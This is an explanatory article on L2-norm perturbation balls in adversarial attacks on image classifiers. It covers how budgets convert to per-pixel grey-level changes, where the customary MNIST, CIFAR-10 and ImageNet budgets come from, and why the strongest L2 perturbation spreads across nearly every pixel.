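# The L2 perturbation ball: how Euclidean-bounded adversarial changes spread across an image, and how visible they are

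## What is an L2 perturbation ball?

An L2 perturbation ball is the set of all images within a fixed Euclidean distance of an original image. Euclidean, or L2, distance is the ordinary straight-line distance given by Pythagoras' theorem, extended from two or three dimensions to the many thousands that an image has. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use the ball to state how far an attacker may alter a picture. If the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels at least one other image in the ball, an attack within that limit exists.

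### An image as a point

A computer stores a picture as a list of intensities, called *values*, with one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour picture. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 to 1. The number of values in an image is its *dimension*, d. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set of 28 × 28 grey images, have d = 784. The small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 have d = 3,072, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has d = 150,528. Each image can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, and the distance between two images is the distance between their points.

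A classifier is a function that takes the list and returns a label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each class, the scores add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. The classifier therefore divides the space of images into regions, one or more for each label, with decision boundaries between them.

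A *perturbation*, written δ, is a list of d numbers that an attacker adds to the values of an image x to get a new image x + δ. If the perturbation is small and deliberately chosen, and the new image is in the wrong region, x + δ is an *adversarial example*. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines these as modified test samples that change the model's prediction but stay similar to the original, for instance by some distance measure. It adds that they "often" remain imperceptible to humans, so some may be noticeable.

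### Four ways to measure one perturbation

A norm reduces a list of numbers to one number, its size. Take a toy image of four values, (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and the perturbation δ = (0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0). The altered image is (0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9). Four norms appear in the literature on attacks:

- The L0 norm counts the values that changed, here 3.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0.
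- The L2 norm squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root: √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) = √0.36 = 0.6.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.4.

The last three belong to the family ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p), with L∞ as the limit as p approaches infinity. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. For L0 on colour images, Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, so altering the red, green and blue of one pixel counts once. Some other attacks count each channel separately.

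Many different perturbations share one L2 norm. The toy image could also take either of the other two changes in this table.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0) | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three perturbations have the same L2 size, although one changes a single value and another changes every value by half as much. This is because L2 squares each change before adding them up. A change of 0.6 adds 0.36 to the squared total and a change of 0.3 adds only 0.09, so four changes of 0.3 add as much as one change of 0.6.

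Dividing the L2 norm by √d gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, which is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 for every row of the table. The two are easy to confuse, and Carlini and Wagner describe L2 distance as "Euclidean (root-mean-square)", though their formula doesn't divide by the number of values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the L2 norm is 388 times the RMS change.

### Balls, spheres and the limits of the scale

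The *budget* ε is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. The *L2 ball* of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. For an image with only two values, plotted with one value on each axis, the ball is a filled circle. The same budget gives a diamond under L1 and a square with sides parallel to the axes under L∞. Under L0, a budget of one changed value gives a cross made of two lines through x, because either value can change by any amount as long as the other stays fixed.

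At equal radius, the diamond fits inside the circle and the circle inside the square. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the corresponding inequalities for any dimension d: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞, and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂. The shapes are similar in two dimensions but differ much more in high dimensions. The corners of the L∞ square are √d times as far from the centre as the edge of the circle, which is 1.4 times for two values, 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for the colour photograph. A budget of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, includes both the norm and the radius in its definition of robustness.

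The *L2 sphere* is the surface of the ball, where the norm equals ε exactly. Some papers define the ball with "less than ε", which excludes the surface but makes no practical difference. Attacks tend to end up on the surface. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), attacks that try to minimise the classifier's confidence in the correct label use the whole budget, and so typically finish on the boundary of the allowed set. Most of the ball's volume is also near the surface, because volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. For an MNIST digit, the inner ball with 99 per cent of the radius holds less than 0.04 per cent of the volume.

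Some points in the ball are not valid images, because each value must also stay between 0 and 1. In the toy example the second value is 0.5, so an attacker cannot change it by 0.6 in either direction. The attacker can use only the part of the ball that lies inside the box of allowed values. For black-and-white pictures, the box removes most of the ball, because a value at 0 can only rise and a value at 1 can only fall. With four such values, one sixteenth of the ball remains, and with hundreds, almost none does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes MNIST digits as essentially binary.

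Perturbations are also restricted by the image file, which can store only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner ignore this restriction while searching for an attack, then round each value to the nearest level. Rounding can make a very small attack fail, so they restore it by adjusting one value at a time. They note that most earlier work did not account for this restriction.

### The ball as a threat model

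A *threat model* is a statement of which changes an attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term a little more broadly, for assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The ball limits the attacker's capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

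Their main argument for stating all this is that a defence without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a team claims that its classifier withstands L2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5. An attacker can refute the claim by fooling the classifier with a perturbation of norm 1.4, but not with one that is small in L∞ and longer than 1.5 in L2, although the second attack may still reveal something useful about the system.

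An L2 threat model comes in two mathematical forms. One asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to: the classifier mislabels x + δ, and every value of x + δ lies in [0, 1].

The other fixes the budget in advance and asks for the worst perturbation within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and every value of x + δ lies in [0, 1].

Here y is the correct label, and the *loss* is a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower score. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres on the fixed-budget form, stated for a general set of allowed perturbations, and trains networks against the worst case in that set. *AttackBench* (2024) calls the two forms "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget" attacks, while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls them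 "optimized" and "constrained" perturbations.

Both forms concern the norm of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. If that norm is 0.8 for some photograph, then every ball of radius 0.8 or more around the photograph contains an adversarial example, and no smaller ball does. Researchers usually cannot solve either problem exactly for a real network, so they run the best attack they have. If the attack succeeds, the true minimum is no larger than the norm of the perturbation it found, but a failed attack establishes little because a better one might succeed.

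The choice of form affects visibility more than one would expect from the mathematics. A minimum-norm search stops as close to the original image as it can get, while a fixed-budget search goes to the edge of the radius the researcher picked, because its objective doesn't reward a smaller change. Images described as "adversarial examples under L2" can therefore differ greatly in how much they have been changed.

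### Where the L2 formulation came from

The L2 version came first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested the common but unstated assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will give the same label to everything in a small enough neighbourhood of that image. They chose a wrong label and looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that would produce it while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Because they could not solve this exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label, and adjusted the weight to find the smallest change that worked.

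They reported that for every network they studied, and for every sample, they found adversarial examples that were very close to the original and "visually hard to distinguish" from it. Their best-known figure shows photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network for the ImageNet photo collection, had labelled correctly. Each appears with an altered copy that the network labelled an ostrich and an image of the difference between the two, magnified tenfold to make it visible. The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.006508. Szegedy and colleagues define distortion for their MNIST experiments as the RMS change in pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. If the same measure applies to the AlexNet examples, their average distortion is less than two steps on the 256-step scale used to store images.

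On MNIST digits, the average distortion that reduced a network's accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 across networks, roughly nine to twenty times the AlexNet figure. The direction of a perturbation mattered far more than its size. The network that failed on every digit at an average distortion of 0.058 made no errors when Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

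The 2013 paper calls the changes both "hardly perceptible" and "imperceptible", but its only evidence is the printed pictures, and it didn't test the images on a panel of observers. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the ImageNet result as differences "indistinguishable to the human eye". Their paper also introduced the fast attack that made L∞ popular, but their argument for L∞ had little to do with eyesight. They argued that if a camera or file format discards differences below 1/255, a sensible classifier should ignore a perturbation in which every change is smaller than that. This argument doesn't apply to L2, because even a modest L2 budget allows one value to change by many times 1/255.

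In 2016, Carlini and Wagner built a strong attack for each of the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. They wrote that the L2 distance "can remain small when there are many small changes to many pixels". They cited earlier work suggesting that such norms approximate human perception reasonably well, but said that none does so perfectly and declined to judge which is best. They inspected the images their L2 attacks produced on CIFAR-10 and reported that they were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

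### Three separate claims

Descriptions of L2 attacks often run three claims together, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The budget is small per pixel only on average, which follows from ε and d. In the toy image, an RMS change of 0.3 still allowed one as large as 0.6.

The claim that the change is spread out over the picture is about what attackers do. The ball contains both concentrated and even perturbations, so Carlini and Wagner are right to say "can" rather than "must". *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found L2 attacks with a budget of 64/255 weaker than L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, and attributed this to the L2 constraint spreading the perturbation across all pixels. But the constraint does not require spreading. An attacker with that L2 budget could move one value by 64/255, eight times what the L∞ budget permits.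 The attacker could not move every value by 8/255 at once, because on a 224 × 224 colour image that would take an L2 norm of about 12, nearly fifty times the budget. This difference in total size seems enough to explain the result. Whether strong L2 attacks do spread their changes depends on the classifier's gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each value.

Only human observers can settle whether people fail to see the change. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, call this invisibility a key implicit assumption of the field, with norms replacing human judgement because nobody can consult a person at each of the thousands of steps in a search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues use a weaker condition in their threat model. They require only that a small change leave the image's true class the same, so a photograph of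 a cat can be visibly speckled and still qualify. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says that researchers favour L2 and L∞ for practical reasons, but it still describes the resulting images as "almost indistinguishable" from the original to a human observer.

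## How much may each pixel change under a given L2 budget?

An L2 budget limits the total change to an image. Since the RMS change per value is the L2 norm divided by √d, an attacker who uses the whole budget ε produces:

RMS change = ε / √d.

Multiplying the result by 255 converts it to *grey levels*, the units of the 0–255 scale on which image files store each value. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 0.5, the result is 0.5 / 55.4 = 0.0090, or 2.3 grey levels. The table shows the same calculation for the usual budgets on MNIST and on ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224.

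| Images | d | √d | L2 budget ε | RMS change (arithmetic) | In grey levels (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 2 | 0.071 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.5 | 0.0090 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 3 | 0.0077 | 2.0 |

ImageNet has the largest budget but the smallest allowed change per value, because its images have 192 times as many values as MNIST's. The allowed change per value is about nine times as large on MNIST as on ImageNet.

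ε/√d is also the budget as a share of the greatest possible L2 distance between two images. That distance is √d, reached when every value moves from one end of its range to the other. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give it as 55.43 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.5 is 0.9 per cent of that, and the MNIST budget is 7 per cent of the MNIST maximum of 28.

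As in the toy image, a single value can change by more than the RMS change. The average absolute change can't exceed the RMS change, and equals it only when every value changes by the same amount.

### Where the customary budgets come from

These budgets come with little justification. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST classifiers against an L2 budget of 2, alongside budgets of 0.3 in L∞ and 10 in L1. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) used the same three budgets and noted that Schott and colleagues had earlier used 1.5 for L2. Neither paper's description of its experiments includes a reason for choosing 2. The choice matters because a budget of 1.5 allows a change of 13.7 grey levels per value, while 2 allows 18.2 (arithmetic).

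The second of these papers used 0.5 for CIFAR-10, again without giving a reason in its description of the set-up. The same figure appears in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then fixed 0.5 as the L2 budget for their public rankings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. They explain that they took thresholds established in the literature, "chosen such that the true label should stay the same" for every image within the budget. This condition, like the one Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set, permits visible changes, and it doesn't explain why the earlier papers chose 0.5 rather than, say, 0.4 or 1.

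The ImageNet figure of 3 has the least support. The AutoAttack paper lists one L2 model for ImageNet, tested at ε = 3, and credits it to Engstrom and colleagues. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) released *robustness package*, a software library for training and testing such models. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), which also trained L2-robust networks on ImageNet, calls its training budget "quite small", but this doesn't explain why that budget was chosen.

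Sharif and colleagues searched the literature for an upper bound on the L2 distance that people cannot perceive, but found no evidence for one. They chose 6 for CIFAR-10 empirically, by checking that people still named the pictures correctly. That is twelve times the customary budget and works out to 27.6 grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly.

Once a public ranking sets a budget, later researchers have a practical reason to keep it, because results at different budgets are hard to compare. For instance, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tested its attacks on the top 15 defences in the CIFAR-10 L2 ranking and always matched the budget to the defence under attack.

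These uses date from 2019 to 2022, so they don't establish what is standard in 2026. Practice was not uniform in 2025. The anomaly-detection paper from that year used an L2 budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, which is half the CIFAR-10 figure and a twelfth of the ImageNet one.

### Three ways to spend 0.5

With an L2 budget of ε, an attacker who changes k values by equal amounts can change each by ε/√k. On a CIFAR-10 picture with a budget of 0.5, they could change the whole picture very slightly, a square patch more strongly, or a single value by half its range. All figures in the table are calculated, and the patches include all three colour channels.

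| What changes | Values changed | Change in each, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.3 |
| Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 4.6 |
| Patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 9.2 |
| Patch of 4 × 4 pixels | 48 | 18.4 |
| One pixel | 3 | 73.6 |
| One value | 1 | 127.5 |

Halving the side of the patch doubles the permitted change. The change in the last row is possible in any picture, because a value between 0 and 1 can always move by 0.5 in at least one direction. But no value can go from 0 to 1, since that change alone would have a norm of 1.

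On ImageNet, an attacker with ε = 3 can turn three black pixels white and leave the other 50,173 untouched, because three colour pixels contain nine values and changing each by 1 gives a norm of √9 = 3. The attacker could instead change every value in the photograph by 2.0 grey levels. On MNIST, a budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

An attacker can also change one pixel drastically and spread small changes over the rest of the image. Squared changes add up, so the ImageNet attacker has a squared budget of 9, and turning one pixel from black to white uses 3 of it. The remaining 6 give a norm of 2.45, which works out to 1.6 grey levels in each remaining value, about a fifth less than the 2.0 allowed if the attacker leaves that pixel alone.

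### L2 budgets beside L∞ budgets

An L∞ budget is easier to interpret because it is the largest change allowed to any value. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or 8 and 4 grey levels. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels. An attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on every value produces a perturbation with a much larger L2 norm than the usual L2 budgets allow. The last two columns contain calculated values.

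| Images | L2 budget | L∞ budget | L2 norm if every value uses the L∞ budget | Values an L2 attacker can move that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 44 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 254 of 3,072 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 36,576 of 150,528 |

Changing every value by the full L∞ budget produces a perturbation 3.5 times as long as the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, and twice as long on ImageNet. The L2 attacker's only advantage is being able to concentrate the change. On CIFAR-10, it can move one value by 127.5 grey levels instead of 8. Neither set contains the other. An L2 ball would need a radius of at least 1.74 to cover every L∞ perturbation on CIFAR-10, and at most 8/255, or 0.031, to fit inside the L∞ box.

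So a classifier may do better at "L2, 0.5" than at "L∞, 8/255" because the total change is smaller, rather than because L2 perturbations are easier to resist. The L∞ budget also varies between papers. Tramèr and Boneh used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, which has an L2 norm of 0.87 when every value changes by that amount, half that of the RobustBench setting.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is "unrealistically strong", because even simple detection algorithms then pick out the altered images almost perfectly. This finding may not carry over to the customary L2 budget, which limits perturbations to less than a third of the L2 norm that the L∞ budget allows. An algorithm may also detect changes that a person can't see.

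### Why a fixed ε means less at higher resolution

If an altered picture is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, it looks the same apart from its size. But each change now occurs four times, so the sum of squares is four times as large and the L2 norm of the perturbation doubles. The L∞ norm stays the same because the size of each change is the same.

Doubling an image's width and height halves the RMS change that a fixed L2 budget ε permits. A budget of 3 works out to an RMS change of 13.8 grey levels per value at 32 × 32 pixels, 2.0 at 224 × 224 and 1.0 at 448 × 448.

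To keep the allowed change per value constant, a researcher has to scale ε in proportion to the image's width. An ImageNet image at 224 × 224 is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, so the equivalent of ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would be 3.5 on ImageNet. The usual ImageNet budget of 3 is slightly stricter than that, though the near match may be a coincidence.

ImageNet models are hard to rank under a fixed L2 budget because they take pictures of different sizes. Croce and colleagues allow different sizes in their ImageNet ranking and apply the same L∞ limit of 4/255 to every model, reasoning that an L∞ constraint acts on each value independently. That reasoning doesn't apply to L2. A fixed ε allows a smaller change per value in a larger picture, so a model that takes larger pictures might look more robust for that reason alone.

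By contrast, the total L2 size of a fixed L∞ budget grows with resolution. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that gradient-based attacks appear to become more detectable as resolution increases, and concludes that results on small images like CIFAR-10's do not generalise well to larger ones. A plausible explanation is that larger images give a detector more altered values to use, each changed by as much as in a small image.

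### Traps in reading a reported budget

An L2 budget on the 0-to-255 scale is 255 times the same budget on the 0-to-1 scale. The customary budgets of 2 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet would therefore become 510, 127.5 and 765. Carlini and Wagner state that switching one grey pixel from full-on to full-off counts as an L2 change of 1.0, "not 255". If a paper doesn't state its scale, you can check the norm against √d, the largest possible on the 0-to-1 scale, where d is the number of pixel values. For an MNIST digit √d is 28, so an L2 norm of 500 must be on the 0-to-255 scale.

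Even careful papers can contain conversion errors. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) labels each L∞ budget with its scale and correctly converts its own limit of 0.15 to 38 grey levels. But it gives 0.2 and 0.3 as approximately 45 and 67, when multiplying by 255 gives 51 and 76.5. Its abstract also has 8/225 where 8/255 would be expected, so the errors may come from mistyping 255 as 225.

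Budgets written as fractions of 255 are easy to misread because their meaning depends on the norm. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 grey levels. An L2 budget of 64/255 lets one value change by 64 grey levels if all the others stay the same. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, each value changes by 0.16 grey levels (64/√150,528).

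Many networks take normalised inputs instead of the original 0-to-1 values. Software subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25 for every channel, every change becomes four times as large, so a budget of 0.5 in normalised units allows a norm of only 0.125 in the picture itself. On CIFAR-10, that works out to 0.6 grey levels per value. If the channels have different standard deviations, a ball in normalised units is an ellipsoid in the original picture, longer in some colour directions than in others.

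Some papers give an RMS change and call it an L2 distance. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report L2 distance as "root-mean-square distortion normalized by the total number of pixels", and say that earlier work does the same. Their summary of attacks on published defences lists an L2 distance of 0.005 for one defence on MNIST and one on ImageNet. As an RMS change, 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels per value, which works out to a norm of 0.14 on MNIST and 1.9 on a 224 × 224 photograph. The ImageNet attack was therefore about two thirds of the customary size. A reader who took 0.005 as an ordinary norm would put the MNIST attack at only 0.25 per cent of the customary budget.

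The wording could also mean that they divided the norm itself by the number of pixels. That reading is almost certainly wrong, because on ImageNet it would imply a norm of about 250 out of a possible 388, which would ruin the photograph. It is harder to tell whether they calculated the RMS change using the number of pixels or the number of values. A colour image has three values per pixel, so dividing by pixels makes the RMS change 1.7 times as large.

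### What rounding removes

An image file can store only whole grey levels. If the original picture came from such a file and a perturbation changes every value by less than half a level, saving the altered picture rounds each value back to the original and erases the perturbation. A change of half a level in every value has an L2 norm of 0.05 on MNIST, 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a 224 × 224 photograph (arithmetic), so saving erases any evenly spread perturbation with a smaller norm. For example, a perturbation with a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, would be lost if it were spread evenly over a photograph of that size. An uneven perturbation of the same norm can survive because some of its values change by more than half a level. Rounding doesn't occur if the researcher passes the unrounded numbers straight to the classifier.

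Rounding also leaves a little of a larger budget unused. With ε = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 attacker can change every value by 2.3 grey levels, but 2.3 rounds to 2, giving a norm of 0.43. Changing every value by 3 levels would give a norm of 0.65, exceeding the budget. To use nearly all of the budget in whole levels, the attacker could change about a quarter of the values by 3 and the rest by 2. Rounding can also increase the norm, because a change of 2.6 becomes 3. An image that was just inside the ball may therefore be outside it once saved.

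Saved images store whole grey levels, so a small approximation in the budget can also affect how much each value may change. Athalye and colleagues write the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 as 0.031 and equate it with 8/256. In grey levels 0.031 is 7.9, so each value in a saved image can change by at most 7 levels, whereas 8/255 allows 8.

The smallest change a file can record in one value is one grey level. Carlini and Wagner report that they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which alters a stored value by one level. Inception v3 normally takes colour pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. If every value in such a picture changes by one level, the L2 norm works out to 2.0, two thirds of the customary ImageNet budget.

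## Why does the strongest change within an L2 budget involve nearly every pixel?

An attacker with an L2 budget may put the whole change into a single value, but that is almost never the best use of it. The reason is easiest to see in a classifier that simply adds up weighted values. Its score is

s(x) = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d + b,

and its label changes when the score passes a threshold. The weight gᵢ is the amount by which the score rises for each unit rise in value i, so the list g is the gradient of the score. A perturbation δ raises the score by g · δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. The attacker wants this gain to be as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

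### The best perturbation for a linear score

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality solves the problem, because it limits g · δ to at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂. To prove it, let u = g/‖g‖₂, a list that points the same way as g and has length 1. A squared length can't be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖δ − ‖δ‖₂u‖₂² = 2‖δ‖₂² − 2‖δ‖₂(u · δ).

Dividing by 2‖δ‖₂ gives u · δ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, and multiplying by ‖g‖₂ gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when δ points the same way as g. The attacker should therefore spend the whole budget in that direction:

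δ* = εg/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

The strongest perturbation changes each value in proportion to its weight in the score. A value with twice the weight changes twice as much, and only a value with zero weight stays the same. The change is therefore spread as evenly or unevenly as the gradient. If a classifier's score depends on only one value of the image, the best perturbation changes only that value.

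A small example has four values, with g = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The squares 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 add up to 1, so ‖g‖₂ = 1. With a budget of 1, the best perturbation is g itself. The table compares it with three others of the same L2 length.

| Perturbation | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| In proportion to g: (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| In proportion to g, without the fourth value: (0.82, 0.41, 0.41, 0) | 0.98 |
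| Equal changes: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 |
| First value only: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 |

Leaving out the fourth value reduces the gain by only 2 per cent. In general, an attacker who may change only some of the values can gain at most ε times the length of g, counting only those values. So the strongest perturbation changes every value that has any influence, but one that skips the least influential values can be almost as strong.

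### Why a small change to every value is cheap

Changing a value uses an amount of the squared L2 budget equal to the square of the change. A change of 0.1 uses 0.01, while increasing a change from 0.9 to 1.0 uses another 0.19. Both steps raise a linear score by the same amount. The first small step on any useful value therefore uses very little of the budget, and each further step of the same size uses more than the one before.

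Suppose the attacker uses the whole budget on the first value, so δ = (1, 0, 0, 0). Reducing that change from 1 to 0.995 lowers the score by 0.004 and frees about 0.01 of the squared budget. That is enough to change the second value by 0.1, which raises the score by 0.04, ten times the loss. Such exchanges keep raising the score until a small amount of squared budget would add the same gain in every value, which means that gᵢ/(2δᵢ) is the same for all of them. The changes are then proportional to the weights, as in the proof.

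Values must also stay between 0 and 1, which can leave some of them unchanged. The best perturbation is then δᵢ = λgᵢ, cut off wherever a value reaches 0 or 1, with λ large enough to use up the budget if possible. If the first value in the example is already at 1, it can't rise, so the best perturbation is (0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33) and the gain falls to 0.6. This limit affects much of an MNIST image, because black background values can't go any darker and the attacker has to leave those with negative weights unchanged.

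### The optimum under other norms

Other norms put different prices on the same changes. The table uses the same g and a budget of 1 in each norm.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8, the largest weight |
| L2 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.0, the L2 norm of g |
| L∞ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.8, the L1 norm of g |

The gains can't be used to compare efficiency, because the L∞ perturbation has an L2 length of 2. Scaled down to length 1, it becomes the equal change, with a gain of 0.9.

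Under L1, each unit of change uses the same amount of the budget no matter how far the value has already moved, so the attacker puts the whole budget into the most influential value. If several values tie, any split between them is equally good. Under L∞, only the largest change counts. Once one value has moved by ε, the others can move just as far without using more of the budget, so every value with a non-zero weight moves the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this sign perturbation is exactly the worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent on the task of telling 3s from 7s.

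L2 lies between the two. A proof for linear classifiers by Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, implies that for any norm Lp with p between 1 and infinity, the size of each change in the best perturbation is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). In the example, the first weight is four times the fourth, so the first value moves four times as far as the fourth under L2, sixteen times as far under L1.5 and twice as far under L3. They also illustrate the pattern with a photograph and VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, where the perturbation tends to cover all pixels as p grows and only a few as p approaches 1.

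### What high dimension adds

Spreading the change matters far more in an image with thousands of values than it does with four, where an attacker who changes only one value still gets 80 per cent of the possible gain. Suppose the gradient points in a random direction, so that no value stands out except by chance. Franceschi and colleagues derive limits for this case, from which we can estimate what share of the maximum gain other perturbations of the same L2 length achieve.

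| Images | Equal changes with the right signs | Best single value | Typical random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, d = 784 | 80% | 13% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 80% | 7% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, d = 150,528 | 80% | 1.3% | 0.26% |

An attacker who knows only whether each value should rise or fall can still get four fifths of the possible gain, while changing only the most influential value achieves very little. The single-value figures overstate the gain for the larger budgets, because no value can move by more than 1. They would be higher for a classifier whose gradient is concentrated on a few values.

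The last column follows from symmetry. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points along g, the d squared coordinates of a random perturbation of length ε still add up to ε². All directions are equally likely, so each squared coordinate averages ε²/d. The typical movement along g is therefore ε/√d, and the typical change in the score is ε‖g‖₂/√d, which is smaller than the maximum by a factor of √d. A random perturbation is also as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about training on images with zero-mean noise. The noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score, so the noisy image is often no harder to classify than the original.

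They also use dimension to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. Under L∞, the largest possible change in a linear score is the budget times the average size of a weight times d, the number of values in the image. As the image grows, the change to each value stays the same size, but the total effect rises with d. The same holds for L2 if the root-mean-square (RMS) change stays fixed. Suppose the weights have an RMS size of 0.01 and the perturbation has an RMS change of 2 grey levels. The worst perturbation then moves the score by 0.06 on an image of 784 values and by 11.8 on one of 150,528. A typical random perturbation moves it by 0.002 and 0.03, respectively.

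This argument assumes that the weights don't shrink as the number of values grows. If training made them smaller in proportion to 1/d, the total effect at a fixed RMS change would stay the same. Even then, the worst perturbation would have about √d times the effect of a random one of equal length, because that ratio doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

### Random noise against the worst case

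Szegedy and colleagues tested random noise alongside their first adversarial examples. One of their MNIST classifiers, a linear one, mislabelled 10 per cent of the unaltered training digits. Perturbations designed for it, with an average RMS change of 0.1, made it mislabel all of them. Gaussian noise of the same RMS size (a standard deviation of 0.1) produced an error rate of 10.1 per cent, and tripling the noise raised that only to 11.3 per cent.

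"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows digits distorted by noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read them, but a classifier still got 51 per cent right, whereas adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Both kinds of change cover the image, so the difference in accuracy comes from their direction. The adversarial perturbation is widespread because it follows a gradient that involves nearly every pixel.

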